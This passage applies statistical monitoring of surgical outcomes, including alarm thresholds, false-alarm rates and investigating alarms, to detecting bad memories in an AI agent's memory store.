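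At the same threshold, a hospital that performs more operations has false alarms more often. If the threshold gives one false alarm per 9,600 patients, a hospital with 1,000 operations a year would have one about every nine or ten years, while a hospital with 250 would have one about every 38 years. Analysts would have to set a higher threshold for the larger hospital to give both the same yearly rate of false alarms.

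An agent's owner has the same choice. With one alarm level for all memories, a good memory that the agent uses 100 times a day will be falsely retired much sooner than one it uses once a day. That may be acceptable, since a bad memory used that often would also do harm 100 times as often. But if a false retirement would be seriously disruptive, the owner may want a higher level for the most heavily used memories.

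### Investigating thousands of alarms

In medicine, an alarm normally starts an investigation. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the deaths that triggered each alarm. The expert might find a risk factor missing from the model, poor care before or after the operation, or a mistake by another member of the team. If a missing risk factor explains the deaths, the analysts should add it.

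The equivalent investigation for a memory would check whether a tool had stopped working, the evaluator had changed or the recent tasks were unusually hard. If hundreds of memories trigger alarms on the same day, a shared cause is more likely than hundreds of bad memories. During the investigation, the system can mark the memory as untrusted, so that the agent checks it before each use.

People can't investigate every alarm in a large memory store. The Datalink had ten signals to examine in three years. If an agent uses each of its 5,000 memories 200 times a year, or a million uses in total, Steiner and colleagues' rate of one false alarm per 9,600 cases would give its owner about 100 false alarms a year, plus the real ones. Raising the alarm level from 4.5 to 6.8 would reduce the false alarms to about 10 a year, but detection would take about 50% longer.

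An automated investigation may therefore be more practical than a higher alarm level, and it would be quicker than most medical follow-up. Gandhi and colleagues note that Datalink analysts have waited 12 weeks for records to become complete enough to use. An agent's automated tests can often return results within seconds.

An agent's owner can also follow up with the controlled comparisons described earlier, whereas a hospital can't operate on the same patient twice with different surgeons. The comparison should include new tasks as well as the failed ones, because tasks that failed partly through bad luck will tend to go better on a second attempt with or without the memory.
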